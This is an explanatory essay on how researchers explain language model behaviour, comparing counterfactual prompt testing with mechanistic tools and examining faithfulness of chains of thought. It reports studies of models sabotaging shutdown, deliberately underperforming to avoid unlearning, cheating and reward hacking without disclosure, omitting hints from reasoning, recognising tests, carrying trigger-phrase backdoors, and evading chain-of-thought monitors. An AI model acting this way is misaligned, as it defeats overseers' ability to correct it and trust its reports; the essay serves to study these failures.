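# Black-box and mechanistic explanations of language model behaviour, and what counts as understanding a model

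## How a language model produces an answer, and two ways to study it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The developers choose the data and the overall design, but they do not write the rules the model uses to pick its words, so nobody can look up the reason for an answer in the code.

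Researchers try to explain a model's answer in two ways. A behavioural explanation identifies the features of the input that, if changed, would change the answer. For example, the model answered "Paris" because the question named France, and it would have answered "Beijing" if the question had named China. A mechanistic explanation ("mechanistic" has several competing senses) identifies the internal parts and causal steps that produced the answer. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, compare the growing interest in model internals to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only what people did, to cognitive neuroscience.

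### From prompt to answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes, step by step, how a transformer gets from a prompt to the next word, for example from "The capital of France is" to "Paris".

The model first converts the text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. We can suppose that the text here has five tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is a vector, which is a list of numbers. "France" starts out as the same vector whatever the surrounding text.

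That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Our prompt has five such streams, side by side, and they pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention block, a number of attention heads look back from each position over the earlier ones, give each position a weight, and add to the current stream a mixture of what they find, in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It compares the stream with a large set of learned patterns and, for each pattern that matches, adds a corresponding vector. So for any one position:

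stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one, "is", can draw on the whole prompt. The model takes its prediction from that position. "France" is one position earlier, so attention has to move whatever the model computes about France to "is" before it can affect the answer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one.

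The model produces that prediction by multiplying the final vector by one more table of weights, the unembedding matrix. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If only three tokens existed, and "Paris" scored 9, "Lyon" 6 and "the" 5, their probabilities would be 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The program then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole procedure again to get the next one. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds, and in each round everything written so far is part of the input.

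### Why seeing every number explains little

Because each block only adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final score for "Paris" as a sum, with one term for the starting vector, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block. The sum is exact if we hold fixed the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the stream. Anyone with the weights can calculate these terms. A term can show that a certain head in a certain layer added 0.8 to the score for "Paris", but not what the head was responding to or whether it would do the same for "Rome".

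A model's activations are hard to interpret partly because there are so many numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model called Gaperon, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. For a five-token prompt, recording the residual stream once after each layer produces 655,360 numbers, not counting those computed inside the blocks. None of them is labelled "France" or "this is a question about capitals". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations in this raw form as "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

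Labelling a model's internal numbers one at a time is difficult because many neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks, do not respond to a single concept, though some seem to. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes some interference between concepts, which stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

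If the superposition hypothesis is right, no single number in the model stands for France. The concept is spread over many numbers, each of which also helps to store many other things. Much of the work on superposition uses small, simplified networks, so researchers have to test how far it describes a full-sized language model. Either way, they have to find the meaningful units before they can say what those units do.

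### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and written outputs. The investigator can change the prompt in any way, such as by replacing "France" with "China" or "capital" with "currency", and read the model's reply. A white-box method also involves reading or changing the model's weights or activations. A company that has the weights is still using a black-box method if it only sends prompts and reads answers.

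Other writers define these terms by level of access, but not all of them mean the same thing by "grey-box". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes its terms from software testing and uses "grey-box" for access to some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it samples. White-box access in that paper means full access, including the ability to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels for outside evaluators. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that runs another company's model and has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights. Those materials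 are all input or output text, so a study of them would be black-box by the definition used here.

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is harder to classify as black-box or white-box evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, counts reading it as a black-box method. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) does much the same when it compares "black-box" monitors with "white-box" probes. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is less clear. It defines black-box access as excluding "intermediate computations", but describes chain of thought as "intermediate reasoning steps" that one may capture through access to the model's internal traces. One practical reason for the ambiguity is that outside evaluators do not always get to see the reasoning. Charnock and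 colleagues list it as something that sometimes accompanies black-box access.

Reading a chain of thought can be counted as a black-box method because the model samples those tokens like any others, and reading them requires no access to activations. Once written, the reasoning becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can influence the answer. But attention may draw on those earlier tokens heavily or hardly at all, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

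People often read a model's chain of thought as though it described how the model reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers that mention chain of thought in their abstracts, the latest from June 2025, and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much each relied on the text as an account of the model's reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on reading the text this way. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. The practice is clearly not rare, although GPT-4o worked from excerpts and will have misclassified some papers, and the medical sample is small.

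Relying on the transcript may also be getting riskier. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can work out more without writing it down, a reader can conclude less from finding nothing suspicious in the transcript.

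### The main white-box tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for our example, a researcher would run the model on many sentences about different countries, record the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to identify each sentence's country from those activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

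Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of China is", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Beijing", that activation carried something the answer depended on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a narrower version, in which the experimenters exchanged only the activation's components along two directions, one identified with the word "France" and the other with "China". The same exchange made the model give China's capital, main language or continent, depending on which the prompt asked for. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange made the expected word the model's top answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength.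 It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The same study applied the technique to a step that appears nowhere in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". When the experimenters replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

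Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour in some direction. For example, one could add a "China" vector during a conversation about holidays and see whether the model's suggestions change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 would normally have ended with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, they added a vector meant to replace rabbits with mice. The couplet then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the verses were garbled.

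A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. They hope to undo superposition, so that each entry, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as "France" or "a question about capitals". The features have no labels, so researchers have to work out what each one means by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of these tools still needs careful interpretation by trained researchers.

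A circuit is a set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. A circuit for our prompt might include feed-forward units that respond to "France", attention heads that carry the result to the last position, and further units that raise the score of "Paris". To confirm a guess like this, researchers have to intervene on the parts and show that the answer changes as the proposed circuit predicts.

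### When a model gives a reason

Suppose someone asks a model whether to hold a conference in Paris or Lyon. It recommends Paris and gives as its reason that more of the delegates can get there by direct train. This reason is sensible, but even if it is also true, it may not be what produced the recommendation.

The trains may not have been the reason the model recommended Paris. The user named Paris first, and the model may tend to choose the first option. Or the training data may have contained far more text about conferences in Paris. In either case, the model could have produced the same sentence about trains, because such a sentence is likely to follow a recommendation of that kind. We therefore can't tell from the wording why the model recommended Paris.

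The difficulty remains even if the model reasons before it answers. It may write three sentences about railways before naming Paris, when its activations already favoured Paris at the last token of the question. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) says that one of the things an overseer would most like to ask a model is whether its chain of thought contributes to its answer or rationalises one it had already reached.

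Behavioural tests can sometimes show that a model uses its chain of thought internally, so *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) is a little too strong in arguing, as a general claim, that they cannot do this alone. An investigator with no access to the internals can rewrite the sentences about railways to give Lyon the direct trains, then let the model continue from there. If it now recommends Lyon, the written reasoning made a difference. If it still recommends Paris, the result is harder to interpret, because the sentences may never have mattered, or they may have mattered until they were changed and another consideration took over. Barez and colleagues similarly hold that changes to the prompt can expose a model that follows a planted hint and then justifies its answer on other grounds, but that only white-box methods will find an internal shortcut to the answer when the written steps are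 coherent.

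## Explaining an output by changing the input

When we give the behavioural explanation that a model's output had property B because the input had feature F, we mean that the output would not have had B if the input had lacked F but otherwise stayed the same. F can be a word, an instruction or the order of two options. B can be anything a reader or a program can recognise in the output, such as a refusal or a recommendation of Paris.

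Explanations of this form are older than language models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan that the lender's program would have approved if the applicant had asked for $16,000 less. If the program always gives the same decision for the same application, one rerun is enough to test this. But a language model samples its words, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Goethals and colleagues conclude that the question has to be how changing the prompt affects the probability of an output.

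### Measuring the effect of a feature

The usual measure compares how often the behaviour occurs over repeated samples:

effect of F on B = rate of B with F − rate of B without F

For example, in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. After they renamed two of the code's parameters, it did so in only 1 of 30.

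In the previous section's example, a user asks whether to hold a conference in Paris or Lyon, naming Paris first. The counts that follow are invented. An investigator samples 100 replies, and 80 recommend Paris. The investigator then swaps the two names, changes nothing else and samples 100 more replies, of which 55 recommend Paris. The estimated effect of naming Paris first is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points.

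Another 200 replies would give somewhat different counts. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each estimated from n samples, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), which is 6.4 points here. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed difference, from roughly 12 to 38 points. With 20 samples of each prompt and the same rates, it would run from about −3 to 53, and the investigator could not rule out that the order made no difference.

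More samples don't help if the edit changes two things at once. Suppose the prompt also mentions that forty delegates are coming from London by train. To find out whether the trains matter, the investigator changes this to "from Marseille by car", and the rate for Paris falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The edit has changed both where the delegates start and how they travel. Testing all four combinations separates the two (these numbers are invented too):

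| Recommendations of Paris | By train | By car |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates from London | 80% | 78% |
| Delegates from Marseille | 52% | 50% |

The starting point makes a difference of 28 points. The means of travel makes a difference of 2, which is well within sampling error.

The changes in a realistic prompt are harder to separate. In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) studied a model that often cheated on a number-guessing test. When they presented the test as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent. But the model's written reasoning suggested that the casual version also encouraged it to look for a hidden trick. The 20-point drop may therefore combine a larger fall with a smaller rise caused by the search for a trick.

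Changing a feature that matters sometimes has no effect, because other features are enough to produce the behaviour. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors, and found a document showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35 per cent, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the experimenters removed several possible reasons for the warning together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but they report a notable drop once the stronger reasons were gone. The measured effect of removing one feature therefore depends on what else is in the prompt.

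### Judging an explanation by its predictions

For most outputs, nobody knows the true cause, so we can't check an explanation against it directly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets you predict what the model would do on changed inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if it sounded sensible.

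The test uses a set of changed questions that bear on the explanation. For each question, a person who has read the explanation either predicts the model's answer or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. The experimenters then put the same questions to the model. Chen and colleagues calculate two scores from the questions the person made predictions for. Precision is the fraction of predictions that match the model's answers. If the person predicted eight answers out of ten and got six right, the precision would be 6/8, or 75 per cent. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of the questions with predictions, so an explanation scores higher if it supports predictions about more varied questions.

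This standard suits cases where the cause of an answer is unknown, because the experimenters only have to run the model on the changed questions. It also excludes explanations that are accurate but useless to a reader. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful to its behaviour, yet a person can't predict answers by reading them. To check that the measure could detect plainly wrong explanations, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

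The score depends on who makes the predictions and which questions they are asked. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had two AI judges predict a model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict many of the answers. A precision score is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the judge's accuracy without the explanation.

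An explanation can also predict well without identifying the cause. If every test prompt that names Paris first also mentions trains, "the model favours the first city" and "the model favours the city with trains" lead to the same predictions. To choose between them, the investigator needs prompts for which their predictions differ.

### A real case: self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models acted to prevent their own shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after a warning that it should comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

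One possible explanation was that the models valued their own survival. Another was that the user had told them both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a study from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They began by reading the model's written reasoning. In the runs where the model had received a warning and still failed to comply, it consistently wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. It also often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. An AI judge found such remarks in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one. Since written reasoning may not reflect what produced an action, they treated the ambiguity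 explanation as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the instructions and the situation. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

| What the model was told or asked to do | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Accepting the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
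| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Compliance means the model immediately asked for the next problem, knowing that this would trigger the shutdown. Anything else counted as a failure, including harmless actions such as trying to submit its answers early. The 7 per cent compliance in the first row therefore doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its figures are not comparable with these.

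The warning raised compliance by 77 points, with a margin of error of about 3. Compliance rose another 16 points when the prompt stated which instruction took precedence, but that edit also told the model to keep asking for problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16-point rise may come from correcting that error.

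A stronger objection is that an emphatic order to accept the shutdown would raise compliance whatever the model's motive. The wiping condition has the same weakness because it kept the order. It shows that any wish to survive was too weak to override a clear instruction in this setting, but not that the model had no such wish. The last row of the table is better evidence because the experimenters returned to the original instructions and removed the conflict by changing when the shutdown came. A model that resisted shutdown in order to survive should have resisted then too. Gemini complied every time, as did o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini in 500 episodes each.

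In Palisade's own follow-up, however, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their setting, it worked less well than their own wording. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour is highly sensitive to how the user phrases the instructions, and acknowledged that neither set of results rules out a mild preference for self-preservation.

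Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive. It agreed that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task, so it did not accept that the new results refuted its findings. It added that the instruction giving shutdown precedence had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested. More generally, it argued that there are so many possible prompts that experimenters can always find some that remove a given behaviour, and perhaps some that produce almost any behaviour. Readers therefore need to know how long the experimenters searched. Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt, but it agreed that finding a behaviour does not explain why it occurs.

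In the online discussion of the study, one critic argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong name for what the edits revealed. The critic thought the model recognises that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal, and merely gives more weight to an explicit instruction. The same reasoning would then reappear with other goals and in situations that no instruction covered. A reply on behalf of the study distinguished a motive to stay on only to finish the assigned task from a motive for self-preservation across all tasks, and said the narrower motive was enough to explain the results. The critic answered that the narrower motive was already the dangerous one, because almost any goal is easier for a model to reach if nobody turns it off.

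Both sides could accept the behavioural explanation that the model failed to comply because its instructions put the task and the shutdown in conflict without clearly ranking them. They disagreed about what this implied for other situations, which these edits did not test. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute is suitably cautious about such evidence and calls ambiguity "one reasonable explanation" when clearer instructions remove a behaviour. In the institute's own large study, strategic factors such as stronger incentives increased unauthorised behaviour, but rewording the instructions had a comparable influence.

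A clarifying edit that fails is also easy to misread, because the model may still have been confused. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test along with a document stating that the model would be "unlearned" instead of deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs. When they added a sentence explaining that the purpose was to measure its maximum ability, the rate was still 34.9 per cent. In many of those runs, R1 acknowledged the sentence in its reasoning and then followed what it took the document to imply. More thorough edits reduced the rate to 4.2 per cent.

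### Why finite testing cannot settle how a model works

All of these results come from a limited number of prompts. There is a general argument that such results can never establish how a model works:

1. An investigator can test only a finite number of inputs.
2. For any finite set of tested inputs, there are possible systems that give the same outputs on all of them and different outputs on some other input.
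3. The test results fit each of these systems equally well.
4. So the results alone cannot tell the investigator which system the model is, or what it will do on the next input.

For example, one system might give the capital of any country you name, and another might do the same unless the prompt mentions a date after 2040, in which case it always answers "Lyon". If no test prompt mentions such a date, the two systems will give the same answers throughout the test. Testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly twenty tokens, although most are gibberish.

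In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could give the same output for every possible input and still differ in a way that matters. He imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. The number of conversations that people could type in that time is enormous but finite, and Block supposes that programmers have listed all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process.

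The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because it only retrieves lines that its programmers thought of in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. Whoever is right about intelligence, looking up a stored reply and working one out are different processes, even if they produce the same words. Similarly, two models could make the same false statement when only one of them believes it.

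Block considered the objection that no one could build his machine. If there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and people exchange a hundred sentences an hour, the list for an hour-long test would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his argument needs the machine to be logically possible, not practical. This is a good answer if the question is what "intelligent" means, but actual language models are unlikely to work like the machine, because their weights could not hold such a list. Block also mentions a more realistic hybrid, with a modest store of prepared conversations and a bag of conversational tricks, which might do about as well as most people. A language model that combined memorised answers with shortcuts would be more like this hybrid, and its size would not rule it out.

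### Models that recognise a test

Finite testing can't rule out that a model behaves differently on some untested input, but this doesn't make such behaviour likely. The risk is greater if the model can detect that it is being tested. Every test prompt may then share a feature that ordinary use lacks, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal how the model behaves without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team regards this as a serious obstacle, because experimenters can't observe how a model would naturally act once it detects a test.

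In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. These models show that a long record of good behaviour doesn't rule out a hidden exception. They also expect that a future model skilled at deceiving its developers would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour.

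Investigators can partly check for this from outside. In the experiment with the investor email, Singh and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test. They distinguish noticing an artificial setting from working out what the experimenters are measuring and adjusting behaviour to suit. Their result suggests that Kimi did no more than notice the setting. But they could sort the runs only by what the model wrote, so a model that recognised the test every time and rarely mentioned it could have produced the same result.

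### What well-chosen tests can rule out

One reply to the argument from finite testing is that it would count equally against every science, since they all draw conclusions from finite samples. Chemists have melted only a tiny fraction of the world's copper. Logic alone doesn't rule out that the next piece will melt at room temperature, but nobody expects it to, because chemists know enough about copper to treat one piece as representative of the rest.

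Statistics can support some generalisations about language models. If an investigator draws prompts at random from some population and finds no failures in n trials, the failure rate for that population is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The 1,000 compliant shutdown episodes therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent for that prompt and setting. The bound does not cover reworded prompts or different tasks, because the sample did not include them. Extending the result to them requires assuming that the model will behave the same way in the new cases. There is less reason to assume this of a language model than of copper, since a change of wording that looks trivial to a person can change the output a great deal.

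A test input is useful when rival explanations predict different outputs for it. Correct answers to new questions can rule out the theory that a model has only memorised the answers to old ones. Swapping Paris and Lyon can rule out the theory that it always picks the first city, if it picks the same city in both orders. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a guide drawn from work on more than 20 test settings, recommends ruling out confusion and conflicting instructions before drawing conclusions about a model's motives.

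These tests cannot rule out an exception that depends on something the investigator never thought to vary. If the trigger is a particular string of twenty tokens, even a billion random prompts will almost certainly miss it. No choice of prompts can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs with the same probabilities on every possible input. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers, but finding out whether the model looked up an answer or worked it out requires examining its internals.

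## The model's own account of its reasons

Someone who wants to know how a model reached an answer can ask it. Many models also write out their reasoning without being asked, so some account of their reasons is nearly always available, though it may not be accurate.

A self-explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and faithful only if it matches what produced the output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that models often give plausible reasons that may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision. A faithful explanation can also sound unconvincing. If a model recommended Paris for a conference because the user named it first, a faithful explanation would give that as the reason, even though it is a poor reason to choose a venue.

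A self-explanation can also be right about the input and wrong about the steps. A model that answers "95" when asked to add 36 and 59 can correctly report that those two numbers determined its answer but still misdescribe how it added them.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute network out of interpretable features, followed which features activated which others, and found two parallel paths.

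One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Its features respond to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and they activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

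When the experimenters asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1, and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is right that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but the traced computation does not include carrying the 1.

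Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the weights until the sums were correct, regardless of the method the model used. The explanations imitate training data in which people describe carrying, and nothing in training required them to match the model's own method.

For most sums, both accounts predict the same correct answer, so we can't tell which is faithful by checking the answer. Mistakes would be more informative. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. A model that estimates the size of the answer poorly could give either 85 or 105, and could be out by ten even in a sum with nothing to carry.

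The tracing strictly applies only to the substitute network, so the experimenters also intervened on Claude itself. The "6 and 9" feature was also active in a journal citation where the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36, which was 1995 (1959 plus 36). When the experimenters replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path helps determine the model's answer, though other mechanisms may also contribute. The addition case is one of the method's successes, and the experimenters report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

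### Planting a hint

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work and requires the weights. A hint experiment is a much cheaper, black-box method. It tests whether a model acknowledges something that changed its answer:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D.
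3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the cue.

Some answers will move to the hinted option by chance. Suppose that each question has four options and that, out of 100 answers, 30 move to the hinted option and 6 move to one of the other two. If chance moves are spread evenly, about 3 of the 30 moved by chance, and the cue accounts for the other 27. If the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 9 of those 27, the model disclosed the cue's influence 33 per cent of the time.

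In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the prompt began with worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue had favoured, only one mentioned the cue. A person might well miss the run of (A)s too, so the models' failure to report it isn't surprising, but failing to mention the user's open suggestion is harder to excuse.

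Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using models trained to reason at length before answering. They tried six kinds of hint, including a correct-looking answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

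One model was trained in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the same type. The experimenters made a controlled change to the prompt or setting, such as adding a hint, and a second model tried to tell from Astra's written reasoning whether the change had influenced the answer. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers in this test, though, cited the added material more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only the reasoning could therefore miss an influence that the answer disclosed.

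None of these results shows that a model was trying to hide anything. A hint is also unusually easy to leave out because using it takes very little computation, whereas a long calculation would be harder to omit. Attention can carry "the professor says D" straight to the answer without the model mentioning it.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought that omits a cause may still help to produce the answer. To find out whether it does, an investigator can cut it short. The investigator takes a finished chain of thought, keeps only the first sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and then repeats this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The table shows how often the early answer might match the final one for two questions with four options each (these numbers are invented too):

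| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy factual question | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Problem with several steps | 24% | 27% | 31% | 85% | 100% |

For the factual question, the model's answer was fixed before it wrote anything. For the second problem, its answer was close to a guess until the third sentence, which must contain something the answer depended on.

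The investigator can then edit that sentence, for example by giving Lyon the direct trains in the conference example, and see whether the final answer changes to fit. Lanham and colleagues (2023) used both techniques in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most of the tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning.

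Both techniques can mislead. A model that can answer without its reasoning may still use the reasoning when it is there. A model may also give the same answer despite a planted error because it read the text carefully and corrected the mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that the text had no influence.

The reasoning may be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it. The professor's remark could lead the model to write three arguments for D, which could then lead it to answer D. Truncation would correctly show that the arguments mattered, but the reasoning would still not mention the remark that prompted them. The investigator can check for this by deleting the remark, keeping the arguments and asking for the answer again. If the model still chooses D, but chooses B when it writes fresh reasoning without the remark, the remark probably influenced the answer through the arguments.

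### What written reasoning reveals in the 2026 models

AI companies use chains of thought to look for misbehaviour, usually by having a second model read them. This works even when the text is an incomplete account of the causes, as long as the reader can infer the property in question from it, such as whether the model cheated. Researchers call such text monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) said that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Before Astra, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

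The tests OpenAI used for Astra come from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Besides the hint-type tests, there are tasks with only a few possible routes to a solution, where the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, and tasks where it has to predict some property of the output. The score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of innocent cases it clears

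A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

The monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had access only to the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra writing less. Astra's reasoning was often short, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. The gap largely closed on several tests when the experimenters compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It remained on the Patient Opinion questions and on a test of destructive actions, so brevity does not explain all of it. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it had access only to actions and final outputs, though in some tests this was because of flaws in the grading or because Astra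 hid its misconduct more clumsily.

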